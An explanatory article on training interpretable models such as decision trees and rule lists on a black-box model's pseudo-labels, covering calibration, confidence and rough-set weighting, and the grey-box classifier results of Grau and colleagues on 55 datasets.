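# Training an Interpretable Model on a Black Box's Labels: Accuracy, Fidelity and Explanation Quality

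## What does it mean to train an interpretable model on another model's labels?

Some machine-learning models, such as a list of if-then rules, are short enough for a person to read. Others usually predict better, but nobody can follow how they arrive at a prediction. Training a readable model on an unreadable model's predictions is an old way to try to get some of the benefits of both.

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients who came in with chest pain. Cardiologists have fully examined 100 of them and recorded whether each has heart disease. For the other 900, the hospital has the same measurements (age, cholesterol, resting electrocardiogram and so on) but no diagnosis. One of the doctors wants to judge new patients using rules she can read before relying on them. She could fit rules to only the 100 diagnosed patients. Or she could train a more powerful model on the 100, have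 it predict a diagnosis for each of the 900, and fit her rules to all 1,000. Adding the predictions can help, even though no cardiologist has checked them, because of how the two kinds of model learn.

### Learning with and without labels

Learning from the 100 patients alone is supervised learning. Each training example pairs a list of features x (the measurements) with a label y (the diagnosis). *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the goal as a function that predicts y for examples outside the training set. When y is one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" and "no disease", the function is a classifier.

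Semi-supervised learning also uses the 900 records without diagnoses, because they show which combinations of measurements are common and where the gaps between groups of patients lie. It assumes that two examples in the same dense region should have the same label, which Amini, Feofanov and colleagues call smoothness in *Self-Training*. If ill and healthy patients form separate clusters, 1,000 records locate the gap between them better than 100 can. The extra records don't help if the diagnosis has little to do with how the measurements cluster, and *Self-Training* cites cases in which unlabeled data had no effect.

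### Readable models and black boxes

The doctor's rules might look like this (they are toy rules, not medicine):

1. If the resting electrocardiogram is abnormal and cholesterol is above 200, predict disease.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain on exertion, predict disease.
3. Otherwise, predict no disease.

This is a rule list, and she goes down it in order, stopping at the first rule that applies. A decision tree arranges the same sort of content in a branching diagram. It starts with one question, such as whether the electrocardiogram is abnormal, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the predicted class. Every path from the top to a leaf amounts to an if-then rule.

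A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Grau, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Using Two Different Strategies for Amended Self-Labeling*, used three common ones. Their random forest combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the examples, with a random subset of the features available at each split. People can read any one of these trees, but they cannot follow the combined effect of all 100. Their neural network passes the features through a layer of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin, often after a mathematical transformation of the features.

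Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. Craven wrote of hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters, and large networks now have billions. He also gave reasons that would apply to fairly small networks. The effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so nobody can determine it in isolation, and a concept that a doctor would recognize may exist only as a pattern across many units.

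A decision tree trained only on the 100 patients would quickly run short of data. The learning algorithm uses all the examples to pick the question at the top of the tree, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats the process within each group. Four rounds of even splits turn 100 patients into 16 groups of about six. Craven observes that questions near the bottom of a tree are often poor choices because the algorithm has so few examples left to base them on.

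When a tree has few examples to learn from, one patient's label can decide which question it uses. C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm, scores a question by information gain, which is the uncertainty in a group before the split minus the weighted average uncertainty after it. The uncertainty is $-\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of the group in class $j$. Suppose a question splits six patients, three of them ill, into a group with two ill and one healthy and a group with one ill and two healthy. The gain is 0.08. If the healthy patient in the first group were diagnosed as ill instead, the gain would be 0.46. With 60 patients in the same proportions, changing one diagnosis in the same way raises the gain only from 0.08 to 0.10.

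A random forest is less affected by such accidents because it averages over many trees grown from different samples. So a forest trained on the 100 patients will often predict better than a single tree trained on the same 100, which is why its predictions on the 900 are useful.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction that is used in training as if it were the true label. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as a list of numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. For one of the undiagnosed patients, the forest might return 0.8 for disease and 0.2 for no disease. A soft label keeps both numbers, while a hard label keeps only the class with the higher number. This patient's hard label would be "disease", the same as for a patient with 0.51 or 0.99 for disease.

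Soft labels tell the next model more, especially when there are many classes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network assigns only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times the one it assigns to "carrot", and the ratio shows how the network generalizes. Because such small numbers hardly affect training, Hinton and colleagues enlarge them. A neural network turns a raw score $z_i$ for each class into a probability

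$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities without changing their order: a patient at 98% for disease when $T = 1$ comes out at about 73% when $T = 4$. Standard decision-tree learners expect one class per example, so soft labels need a workaround there. One is to enter the patient twice, as ill with weight 0.8 and as healthy with weight 0.2.

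The enlarged dataset combines the 100 diagnosed patients with the 900 pseudo-labeled ones. Building it from a model's own predictions is called self-labeling, and the interpretable model trained on it is called the student. The pseudo-labels pass on how the black box generalizes from the 100 diagnosed patients to 900 other realistic patients, including its errors, but they contain no new medical observations. If the black box labels 85% of the undiagnosed patients correctly, about 135 of the 900 pseudo-labels are wrong, and nothing in the data marks which ones.

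### Where the idea came from

Training a model on its own predictions goes back at least to Scudder (1965). *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* analyzed a "taught" machine and then an "untaught" one that used its own output in place of a teacher's answers. The modern form is self-training. A classifier learns from the labeled examples, assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabeled examples on which it is most confident, adds them to the training set, and repeats the process until it can label no more examples. The method is still in everyday use. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of software that outlines structures in medical images, describes much the same loop. In plain self-training, a single model both produces the labels and learns from them. The goal is accuracy, and the process does not make an opaque model interpretable.

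Other researchers came to the idea because they wanted to understand neural networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for turning a trained network into rules to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has recently returned. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure, and later reviews have mostly kept this classification.

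Decompositional methods work out which inputs activate each of the network's units, then combine the results into rules that predict classes from features. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs, and look for rules that reproduce the pairing, without examining the units. Some methods, which the surveys label eclectic, inspect the units but derive rules that link features directly to classes.

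Craven gives an example network small enough to work through both approaches by hand. It has five yes/no features with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it answers "yes" when the weights of the features that are present add up to more than 9. If features 1 and 2 are present and feature 5 is absent, the total is at least 10 whatever the other two are, so "1 and 2 and not 5" is an exact rule for "yes". A decompositional method finds this rule from the weights, while a pedagogical method can find it by running the network on all 32 possible inputs. With 30 features, though, there are over a billion possible inputs. There are even more candidate rules, $3^{30}$ or about 200 trillion, because each feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or be left out.

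The solution is to query the network on a sample of inputs and generalize from its answers, which makes rule extraction an ordinary learning problem with the network supplying the labels. Craven and Shavlik did this in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* with TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's answers. In their experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. When too few real examples reached the lower parts of the tree, it generated new ones and queried the network for their labels. Since the procedure needs only inputs and outputs, it can work just as well on a random forest or any other black box that returns a class. Every scheme in which a student model learns from a black box's labels is pedagogical in this sense.

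Other researchers wanted models that were small and needed little computation to run. *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* (2000) describes replacing a collection of classifiers with one neural network, trained on artificial cases whose soft labels came from the collection's votes. Rich Caruana and collaborators developed the approach under the name model compression. Ba and Caruana explain in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that unlabeled data goes through the large model, and the small model trains on the resulting scores and never on the original labels. A perfect copy would therefore repeat the large model's mistakes. In Caruana's earlier work, small networks with a thousandth of the parameters were often as accurate as the collections they copied.

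Hinton and colleagues generalized the method and named it distillation. On images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. But this student was itself a neural network, with two layers of 800 units, and was no easier to interpret than its teacher. A tree of a dozen questions can store far less of what a large model has learned, so it may not recover as much.

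The grey-box classifier combines these lines of work. In *Grey-Box Model*, Grau, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) proposed having a black box label the unlabeled data, then training a readable student on the enlarged dataset to make the final predictions. They reasoned that black boxes classify new cases more reliably than readable models do when labeled data is limited. The problem they had in mind resembles the doctor's. A project on inherited heart-rhythm disorders had to assess whether 23,278 gene variants cause disease, but experts had time to classify only a small part of them by hand.

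### What the student is for

A hospital could use the doctor's tree in two ways. It might delete the forest once it has the 900 pseudo-labels and use the tree to diagnose new patients. The tree then replaces the black box, so its diagnoses need to be right. Or the hospital might have been running the forest for a year when an auditor asks how it diagnoses patients. A tree trained on the forest's outputs then serves as a surrogate, a readable description of a model that stays in use. If the forest wrongly clears a certain kind of patient, the auditor needs a tree that makes the same mistake, even though that would make the tree worse for the doctor to diagnose patients with.

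Accuracy is the share of unseen cases on which a model gives the true label. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs. The same trees can score differently on the two measures. Craven and Shavlik ran TREPAN on records of 303 heart-disease patients from Cleveland, testing each tree on patients held back from training. The trees gave the true diagnosis for 81.8% of the test patients and the same answer as the neural networks for 94.1%. The networks gave the true diagnosis for 84.5%, and C4.5 trees trained on the true diagnoses did so for 71.0%.

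Explanation quality is the degree to which reading the student gives a person a correct and usable understanding of how the black box behaves. It is much harder to quantify than accuracy or fidelity. A tree might match a forest on nearly every patient by splitting on cholesterol, while the forest relies mainly on a blood-pressure reading that is correlated with cholesterol.

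## How does a self-labeling grey-box classifier work?

The grey-box classifier that Grau and colleagues proposed in 2016 gives every pseudo-label from the black box the same weight as a true label, so the interpretable model also learns the black box's mistakes. Their 2020 version tries to reduce this problem by giving doubtful pseudo-labels less weight, which they call amending.

A weight sets how much a case counts in training. When C4.5 works out the information gain of a question, a patient with weight 0.5 adds half a patient to the total for his class. The full procedure has five steps:

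1. Weight each diagnosed patient according to how common his class is.
2. Train the black box on the diagnosed patients, using those weights.
3. Have the black box label every undiagnosed patient.
4. Weight each pseudo-labeled patient according to how reliable the label seems.
5. Train the student on all the patients, using their weights.

The weights matter only during training, so the doctor reads the finished rules as she would any others.

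### Class weights

The first weights deal with imbalance. If only 2 of the 100 diagnosed patients were ill, a model could be right 98% of the time by calling everybody healthy. For a diagnosed patient $x$ in class $y$, the weight is

$$w(x, y) = \frac{|L_{\min}|}{|L_y|}$$

where $|L_y|$ is the number of diagnosed patients in his class and $|L_{\min}|$ is the number in the smallest class. With 30 ill patients and 70 healthy ones, each ill patient has weight 1 and each healthy patient 30/70, or 0.43. Both classes then add up to 30.

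These weights come from the diagnosed patients alone. If illness is much rarer or more common among the other 900, the enlarged dataset can end up unbalanced again, and Grau and colleagues note that it might need rebalancing after the labeling.

### Confidence weights

For the pseudo-labels, the simpler of the two weightings is the black box's own confidence. If the black box assigns patient $u$ to class $y$, then

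$$w(u, y) = h(u, y)$$

where $h(u, y)$ is its probability for that class. A patient with 0.8 for disease and 0.2 for no disease enters the enlarged dataset as ill, with weight 0.8.

Confidence weighting discards the other 0.2, which a soft label would keep. This makes the most difference for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Under confidence weighting, ten patients with a 0.6 probability of illness count as six ill patients and no healthy ones, whereas soft labels would count them as six ill and four healthy.

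Even so, the weighting reduces the influence of errors. Suppose the forest labels 600 of the 900 patients with a confidence of 0.95 and the other 300 with 0.65, and that these probabilities are accurate. About 30 of the confident labels and 105 of the doubtful ones are wrong, or 15% of the total. After weighting, the wrong labels have about 97 of a total weight of 765, or 12.6%. The gain is modest, and it can't be very large with two classes, because the winning class always has a probability of at least 0.5. Even a random guess therefore gets half the weight of a certain label.

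*MAST* (2026), a paper on detecting animal sounds in recordings, proves that confidence weighting lowers the share of error in this way whenever confidence varies and higher confidence goes with fewer mistakes. The probabilities only have to be in the right order for this to hold, but how much the weighting helps depends on their actual values.

### Calibrating the black box

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the patients to whom the forest gives a 0.8 probability of disease should have it. Grau and colleagues require a calibrated black box because uncalibrated probabilities are not a sound measure of confidence.

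Many models produce distorted probabilities. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. Support vector machines and boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, pushed probabilities toward the middle. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class, pushed them toward 0 and 1. Either distortion can make the weighting ineffective, because if nearly every confidence is around 0.6, or nearly every one is around 0.99, all the pseudo-labels count about the same.

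Platt scaling corrects a model's raw score $f$ by passing it through an S-shaped curve:

$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(Af + B)}$$

The method picks the $A$ and $B$ that make the true labels of a set of calibration patients most likely. With $A = -2$ and $B = 0$, for example, a raw score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5 and a raw score of 1 becomes 0.88. The model must not have been trained on the calibration patients, because it can separate its own training patients perfectly, and the fitted curve would then jump straight from 0 to 1. The method also guards against this by using targets slightly inside 0 and 1. With 30 ill and 70 healthy calibration patients, the targets are 0.97 for the ill and 0.014 for the healthy.

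Isotonic regression drops the S shape and assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. For example, five calibration patients, ordered from lowest to highest score, might have the diagnoses 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means ill. The second and third diagnoses are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, giving probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With more patients, it keeps merging neighbors until nothing is out of order, which produces a staircase-shaped curve.

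The staircase can correct any distortion that preserves the order, but it also fits noise in the data. In the example, its top step is at 100% based on two patients. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of calibration cases from 32 to 8,192 and found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good.

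Those numbers are a problem for a method meant for situations in which labels are scarce. One of the 55 datasets that Grau and colleagues used, on appendicitis, has 106 cases, and only 11 keep their labels in the hardest setting. Setting some of those aside for calibration would leave the black box very few to train on. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, describes cross-validation as one way around this. It splits the data into parts and uses each part in turn for calibration while the model trains on the others. That uses every label, although 11 is still very few.

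Grau and colleagues applied Platt scaling to their support vector machine but did not calibrate their random forest. They wrote that forests do not need calibration and cited Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, whose results are more mixed. Bagged trees, which resemble a forest but may use any feature at every split, were well calibrated, while random forests were "less clear cut" and not well calibrated on five of the eight problems. A forest can return a probability of 0 only if every tree does, so a few trees that disagree move its probabilities for the clearest cases toward 0.5. Even before calibration, though, forests were among the best of the ten methods.

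Later evidence suggests that leaving a random forest's probabilities uncalibrated does little harm. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. On two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncalibrated probabilities of eight standard models, including random forests. Plain isotonic regression also did worse than a variant that replaces its steps with connected sloping lines. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers and found that Platt scaling improved log-loss, a standard penalty for bad probabilities, in only about half of the cases.

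The class weights are a more specific worry. A forest trained on the weighted patients estimates probabilities for a population in which illness is as common as health. If the true chance of disease is $p$ and each healthy patient has weight $w$, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly returns

$$\frac{p}{p + w(1 - p)}$$

With $w = 0.43$, the forest labels a patient ill with a confidence of 0.61 when his actual chance of disease is 40%. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, found that the probabilities from class-weighted tree ensembles split into two clumps on a dataset of 7,043 telephone customers. Temperature scaling did not correct them. Isotonic regression worked best on four of the five models tested, but that dataset had thousands of labels available for fitting it.

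A model that is calibrated on labeled cases can still be miscalibrated on unlabeled ones. *DiCaP* (2025), which proposes a weighting for cases with several labels each, also argues that a pseudo-label's weight should reflect its chance of being correct. It advises against estimating that chance from the labeled set, because the same confidence can correspond to different error rates on labeled and unlabeled cases.

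### Weighting by similar cases

Confidence weighting also assumes that the original diagnoses are right. But doctors make mistakes, and a dataset assembled from several hospitals may contain near-identical patients with opposite labels. The other weighting that Grau and colleagues propose is based on rough set theory, a mathematical treatment of inconsistent data, and needs no probabilities from the black box.

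It starts with a measure of how far apart two patients are:

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \omega_t\, \rho_t(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_t \omega_t}}$$

For a numerical feature such as cholesterol, $\rho_t$ is the squared difference between the two patients' values, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. For a categorical feature such as the type of chest pain, $\rho_t$ is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. The factor $\omega_t$ is the feature's information gain, so more informative features get more weight. Two patients are similar if $1 - d$ is at least 0.98. This test is strict, because patients with different types of chest pain can pass it only if that feature accounts for no more than 0.04% of the total information gain.

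Every patient counts as similar to himself. Once the black box has labeled everybody, each patient falls into one of three regions of a class such as "disease":

- the positive region, if everyone similar to him has the label "disease"
- the negative region, if nobody similar to him has it
- the boundary region, if some do and some don't

The next step is to compute three memberships for a patient $x$ with label $y$. His positive membership $\mu_P$ is the number of patients in the positive region of $y$ who are similar to him, divided by the size of that region. The boundary and negative memberships, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_N$, work the same way. His weight is

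$$w(x, y) = \varphi(\mu_P + 0.5\,\mu_B - \mu_N)$$

where $\varphi$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The idea is that a label is probably right if all the patient's lookalikes share it. Mixed evidence counts half as much, and lookalikes who clearly belong to another class count against the label. Because the formula applies to the whole enlarged dataset, a doctor's diagnosis can lose weight as well as a pseudo-label.

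In a small worked example, a hospital has 14 patients. Six have diagnoses, two ill and four healthy, so the class weights are 1 for ill and 0.5 for healthy. The patients form three groups, and each patient is similar to everyone in his group and to no one else. The sigmoid is the standard $\varphi(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

| Group | Patients | Label | Source of the label | Weight in the confidence scheme | Rough-set weight |
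|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | disease | diagnosis | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| A | 3 | disease | forest, at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| B | 3 | no disease | diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | no disease | forest, at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | no disease | diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C | 3 | disease | forest, at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

For "disease", group A is the positive region, group B is the negative region and group C is the boundary. A patient in group A is similar to all five members of the positive region, so $\mu_P = 5/5 = 1$, the other memberships are 0, and the patient's weight is $\varphi(1) = 0.73$. A patient in group C with the label "disease" has $\mu_B = 4/4 = 1$ and weight $\varphi(0.5) = 0.62$. For "no disease", group B is the positive region, group A is the negative region and group C is still the boundary.

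The diagnosed patient in group C resembles three people whom the forest labels as ill, and his diagnosis may be wrong. The rough-set weighting keeps his label but cuts his weight to 0.62, compared with 0.73 for the other diagnosed patients. It cuts the weights of the three similar people by the same amount, because the calculation does not show which of the four labels is wrong.

The confidence scheme gives him a weight of 0.5, but only because he belongs to the larger class. The undisputed healthy patients in group B get the same weight. The published algorithm keeps these class weights for diagnosed patients when it trains the student, so each of the forest's three doubtful guesses in group C counts for more than the one real diagnosis.

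As written, the rough-set formula's negative term is always zero, because anyone similar to a patient labeled "disease" has at least one similar patient with that label and so cannot be in the negative region. With the standard sigmoid, no weight can then fall below $\varphi(0)$, which is 0.5, however doubtful the label is.

Dividing by the size of the region causes more trouble. If the hospital had ten groups like A, the positive region would contain 50 patients, $\mu_P$ would drop to 5/50, and the weight of a patient in group A would be 0.52, lower than the 0.62 for the disputed patients in group C. In a large dataset where each patient resembles few others, most weights could be close to 0.5. Dividing by the number of patients similar to $x$ would keep the weights at 0.73 and 0.62 whatever the size of the dataset.

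Weights all near 0.5 do little to separate good labels from bad ones, but they can still change the student. With such weights, a tree learner that requires a minimum total weight in every leaf will stop splitting sooner. This may partly explain why Grau and colleagues found that rough-set weighting shortened the student's rules without clearly changing its accuracy.

### Adding only the most confident labels

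An iterative variant of the grey box leaves out doubtful labels instead of giving them less weight. It trains the black box in the self-training loop, adding only predictions above a confidence threshold to the training set before each retraining. The student trains once, at the end, on everything the loop has collected. The rationale is that reducing the number of wrong labels matters more than keeping every case.

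With a threshold of 0.9, the forest that labeled 600 patients with 0.95 confidence and 300 with 0.65 would add only the 600 in the first round. About 30 of those labels, or 5%, would be wrong, whereas under confidence weighting wrong labels would carry 12.6% of the total weight. The other 300 patients, who are the hardest to diagnose, would wait for later rounds and might never be added.

Grau and colleagues call the iteration "a strange approach", because confidence weighting already reduces the need for it and takes only one pass. That is a fair point about selecting labels, but the loop also retrains the black box, which weighting does not do. In the one-pass scheme, the forest learns only from the 100 diagnosed patients. In the loop, the forest that labels the last 300 has also learned from the 600 labeled earlier, which may help it label them correctly. However, it has also learned from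 30 wrong labels as though they were diagnoses, and the basic loop never rechecks them.

The threshold is also hard to justify. *Uncertainty-aware Long-tailed Weights Model the Utility of Pseudo-labels for Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) notes that the choice is subjective and that different thresholds can produce very different pseudo-labels. According to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), thresholds work in practice, but their theoretical justification is heuristic.

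Weighting and thresholds both give easy cases more influence on the student. The 600 confident patients make up 67% of the pseudo-labeled cases but carry 75% of the weight under confidence weighting, and they are the only ones the loop adds in its first round. Grau and colleagues warn that high weights on a small subset make the student a less global and more local description, which mainly explains the cases the black box was surest about. They consider this acceptable because it makes sense to explain the most certain predictions and the student may need fewer rules. But a doctor may most want rules for the patients who are hard to diagnose, and those patients have the least influence on the rules.

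## Does the enlarged dataset make the student more accurate?

The pseudo-labels are useful to the doctor only if rules fitted to all 1,000 patients diagnose new patients better than rules fitted to the 100 whom cardiologists examined. Few experiments make this exact comparison. Most vary something else, such as which black box supplies the labels, so their results need careful interpretation.

### Why more cases could help

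The simplest argument for a gain in accuracy is that the student has more data to learn from. With 1,000 patients, the 16 groups at the bottom of a four-question tree hold about 62 patients each instead of six. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, warned that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit, meaning that they pick up accidents of the sample, unless the training set grows exponentially with the tree's depth. As one remedy, they suggested using a neural network to label a large stock of unlabeled data and growing the tree on that.

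Larger groups also make a tree less sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the forest mislabels 15% of the 900 patients and the mistakes are spread evenly across the 16 groups. Each group then has about 56 pseudo-labeled patients, about eight of them mislabeled, so the majority label is still correct. In principle, a tree can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

The black box may also reduce the effect of errors in the original diagnoses. A tree grown on 100 patients can use a question just to separate one misdiagnosed man from everyone else. He has less effect on a forest, because he is missing from about a third of the random samples used to grow its trees. The forest will usually give the correct label to undiagnosed patients who resemble him, and they may well outnumber him in the enlarged dataset.

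Finally, the 900 records show what kinds of patients the hospital gets, so the learning algorithm uses a short tree's few questions on the most common kinds. This is a weaker benefit than people usually expect from semi-supervised learning. In the one-pass grey box, the forest learns the boundary between ill and healthy from the 100 diagnosed patients before it receives any of the others. The 900 records affect how the tree approximates that boundary, but they can't improve the boundary itself.

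### Why they could do harm

Pseudo-labels add no new medical observations, so they can't fill a gap in the 100 diagnoses. If none of the 100 patients had a rare form of heart disease, the forest couldn't have learned to recognize it, and the doctor's rules are unlikely to cover it however many pseudo-labeled records the hospital adds.

The forest's mistakes are also rarely spread evenly across patients. A forest tends to give similar patients the same label, so if it is wrong about one patient, it is probably wrong about others like her. Suppose the 100 include three women over 75 with unusual symptoms, all of them ill, and the 900 include 27 similar women, whom the forest labels healthy. A tree grown on the diagnoses alone might correctly classify the three as ill. In the enlarged dataset, the 27 "healthy" labels outnumber the three diagnoses, so the tree predicts "healthy" for these women.

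A weak black box makes this much worse. If the forest labels the 900 cases less accurately than a tree trained on the 100 would have, the student learns from worse labels than it could have produced itself, and these outnumber the true labels nine to one. The danger is greatest when true labels are extremely scarce, because the black box also has very little to learn from. A tree that already has thousands of true labels doesn't need many more cases. So the enlarged dataset should help most when there are too few true labels to train an accurate tree but enough to train an accurate forest.

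### The test on 55 datasets

Grau and colleagues ran the largest test of the grey box, using 55 tabular datasets with about 100 to 19,000 cases, 2 to 90 features and 2 to 28 classes. They kept 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in each training set, hid the rest, and tested the student on separate cases. The datasets and splitting procedure came from Triguero, García and Herrera (2013), *Self-labeled techniques for semi-supervised learning*, a survey of methods that train on their own predictions. The 10% setting is very hard for some of the smaller datasets, such as one on zoo animals that keeps about ten labels for seven classes.

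Each of the three black boxes (random forest, neural network and support vector machine) labeled data for three students: a C4.5 tree, PART and RIPPER. PART makes a rule list by growing part of a C4.5 tree, turning its most confident leaf into a rule, removing the cases that the rule covers and repeating the process. RIPPER also adds one rule at a time, but it simplifies its rules by checking them against held-out cases.

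The main score was Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of test cases the student labels correctly, and $p_e$ is the share it would label correctly by chance, given how often it predicts each class and how common each class is. If 30 of 100 test patients are ill, a model that labels every patient healthy has an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of 0. A model that labels 30 patients ill and gets 80 of the 100 labels right has a kappa of 0.52.

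The choice of black box mattered most. With 10% of the labels and no weighting, students that learned from the random forest had a mean kappa of 0.55 or 0.56, compared with 0.50 or 0.51 for those that learned from the neural network and 0.49 or 0.50 for those that learned from the support vector machine. Students of the forest did as well with 10% of the labels as students of the other two did with 30%. Grau and colleagues compared the forest with each alternative for every student and every amount of labeling, and the forest's advantage was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The advantage did not hold on every dataset, though. With 10% of the data labeled, PART did better with the forest's labels than with the neural network's on 39 datasets and worse on 13.

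The choice of student made little difference. For a given black box and amount of labeling, the mean kappas of the three unweighted students differed by at most about 0.01. Kappa varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 around these means.

Weighting the pseudo-labels did not improve prediction either. Grau and colleagues made 24 comparisons between a student of the forest with and without weights. Seventeen showed no significant difference, and in the other seven the unweighted student did better on most of the datasets. Four of those seven involved RIPPER with rough-set weights. Its mean kappa was 0.53 with weights and 0.55 without when 10% of the data was labeled, and 0.59 with weights and 0.62 without when 40% was labeled. Grau and colleagues recommend this combination as the best compromise between accuracy and a short rule list, but the shorter list comes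 with a small, fairly consistent reduction in kappa.

Giving doubtful labels less weight reduces the influence of wrong ones, but it doesn't help. This may be because correct labels already outnumber scattered errors, and the damage comes from errors shared by a whole group of similar patients. If the forest assigns high probability to the wrong labels in such a group, they keep most of their weight.

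### Separating labels from cases

In the main experiment, labeled and pseudo-labeled cases come from the same training set, so increasing the number of labeled cases leaves fewer to pseudo-label. A student with 40% of the labels has more true labels, fewer pseudo-labels and a forest trained on more labeled cases than a student with 10%. The rise in kappa from about 0.56 to 0.62 therefore doesn't show whether the pseudo-labeled cases helped.

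In another experiment, Grau and colleagues varied the amounts of labeled and unlabeled data separately. They kept 20% of each dataset for testing and split the rest into two equal pools, one for labeled cases and one for unlabeled cases. They then drew different amounts from each pool. The black box was a random forest, and the student was RIPPER with rough-set weights.

Accuracy and kappa both rose as labeled or unlabeled cases were added. The steepest rise came from adding labeled cases when there were few unlabeled ones. Adding unlabeled cases also clearly helped when labels were very scarce, at 5%, and helped somewhat even when labels were most plentiful. The forest trains only on labeled cases, so adding unlabeled ones doesn't change it. The improvement from adding them must therefore come from giving the student more cases to learn from.

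This is the study's best evidence that enlargement itself makes the student more accurate. It is also the least precisely reported, since the results appear only as surface plots averaged over all 55 datasets, with no table or significance test. The setup also favors enlargement, because the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same population. In a real hospital, the 100 patients who got a full examination may be the ones who looked most ill, and a forest trained on them could do much worse on the other 900.

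Grau and colleagues report no kappa or accuracy for students trained on the labeled cases alone. They did train such students, since they report how many more rules the grey box needs than these students do. But they say only that readable models generally predict very poorly when labels are scarce. They also give no figures for the black boxes alone, so we can't work out how much of the performance gap between a plain tree and a forest the grey box closes.

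### How much of the lead comes from the random forest?

Grau and colleagues also compared the grey box with the four methods that had done best in the survey by Triguero and colleagues. All four combine several classifiers that label cases for one another. In tri-training, three C4.5 trees learn together, and when two agree on a case's label, the third learns from it. Co-bagging uses a committee of C4.5 trees. Democratic co-learning combines a C4.5 tree, naive Bayes and a method that copies the labels of the nearest known cases. Co-training usually gives two classifiers different features and has each label cases for the other. The version in this comparison used support vector machines.

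The grey box in the comparison used a random forest, PART and rough-set weights, and it had the highest mean kappa throughout. The table compares that result with those of the unweighted grey boxes that used the other two black boxes. Each range covers the three students.

| Method | Underlying learner | 10% labeled | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey box, PART with rough-set weights | random forest | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
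| Grey box, unweighted | neural network | 0.50–0.51 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Grey box, unweighted | support vector machine | 0.49–0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Tri-training | C4.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Co-bagging | C4.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Democratic co-learning | C4.5, naive Bayes, nearest neighbors | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Co-training | support vector machine | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

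With 10% labeled, the grey box beat each of its four rivals on at least 39 of the 55 datasets, and all four differences were significant. With 40% labeled, it beat co-training on only 28 datasets and lost on 27.

The grey box's lead seems to come entirely from the random forest, which none of the rivals used. With a neural network or a support vector machine as the black box, the grey box scores 0.49 to 0.51 at 10% labeled, about the same as the rivals' 0.48 to 0.51. At 40% it scores 0.56 or 0.57, no better than co-bagging and worse than the other three rivals. In the most direct comparison, where the grey box and co-training both use support vector machines, the grey box is slightly ahead at 10% and about 0.03 behind at 40%.

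A fairer test would have included a rival method that also uses a forest. Grau and colleagues describe one, Co-Forest, but did not run it. They also chose PART with rough-set weights for the comparison because it had the best kappa on these same datasets, although that can't have helped much because most of the students trained on the forest's labels had similar kappas.

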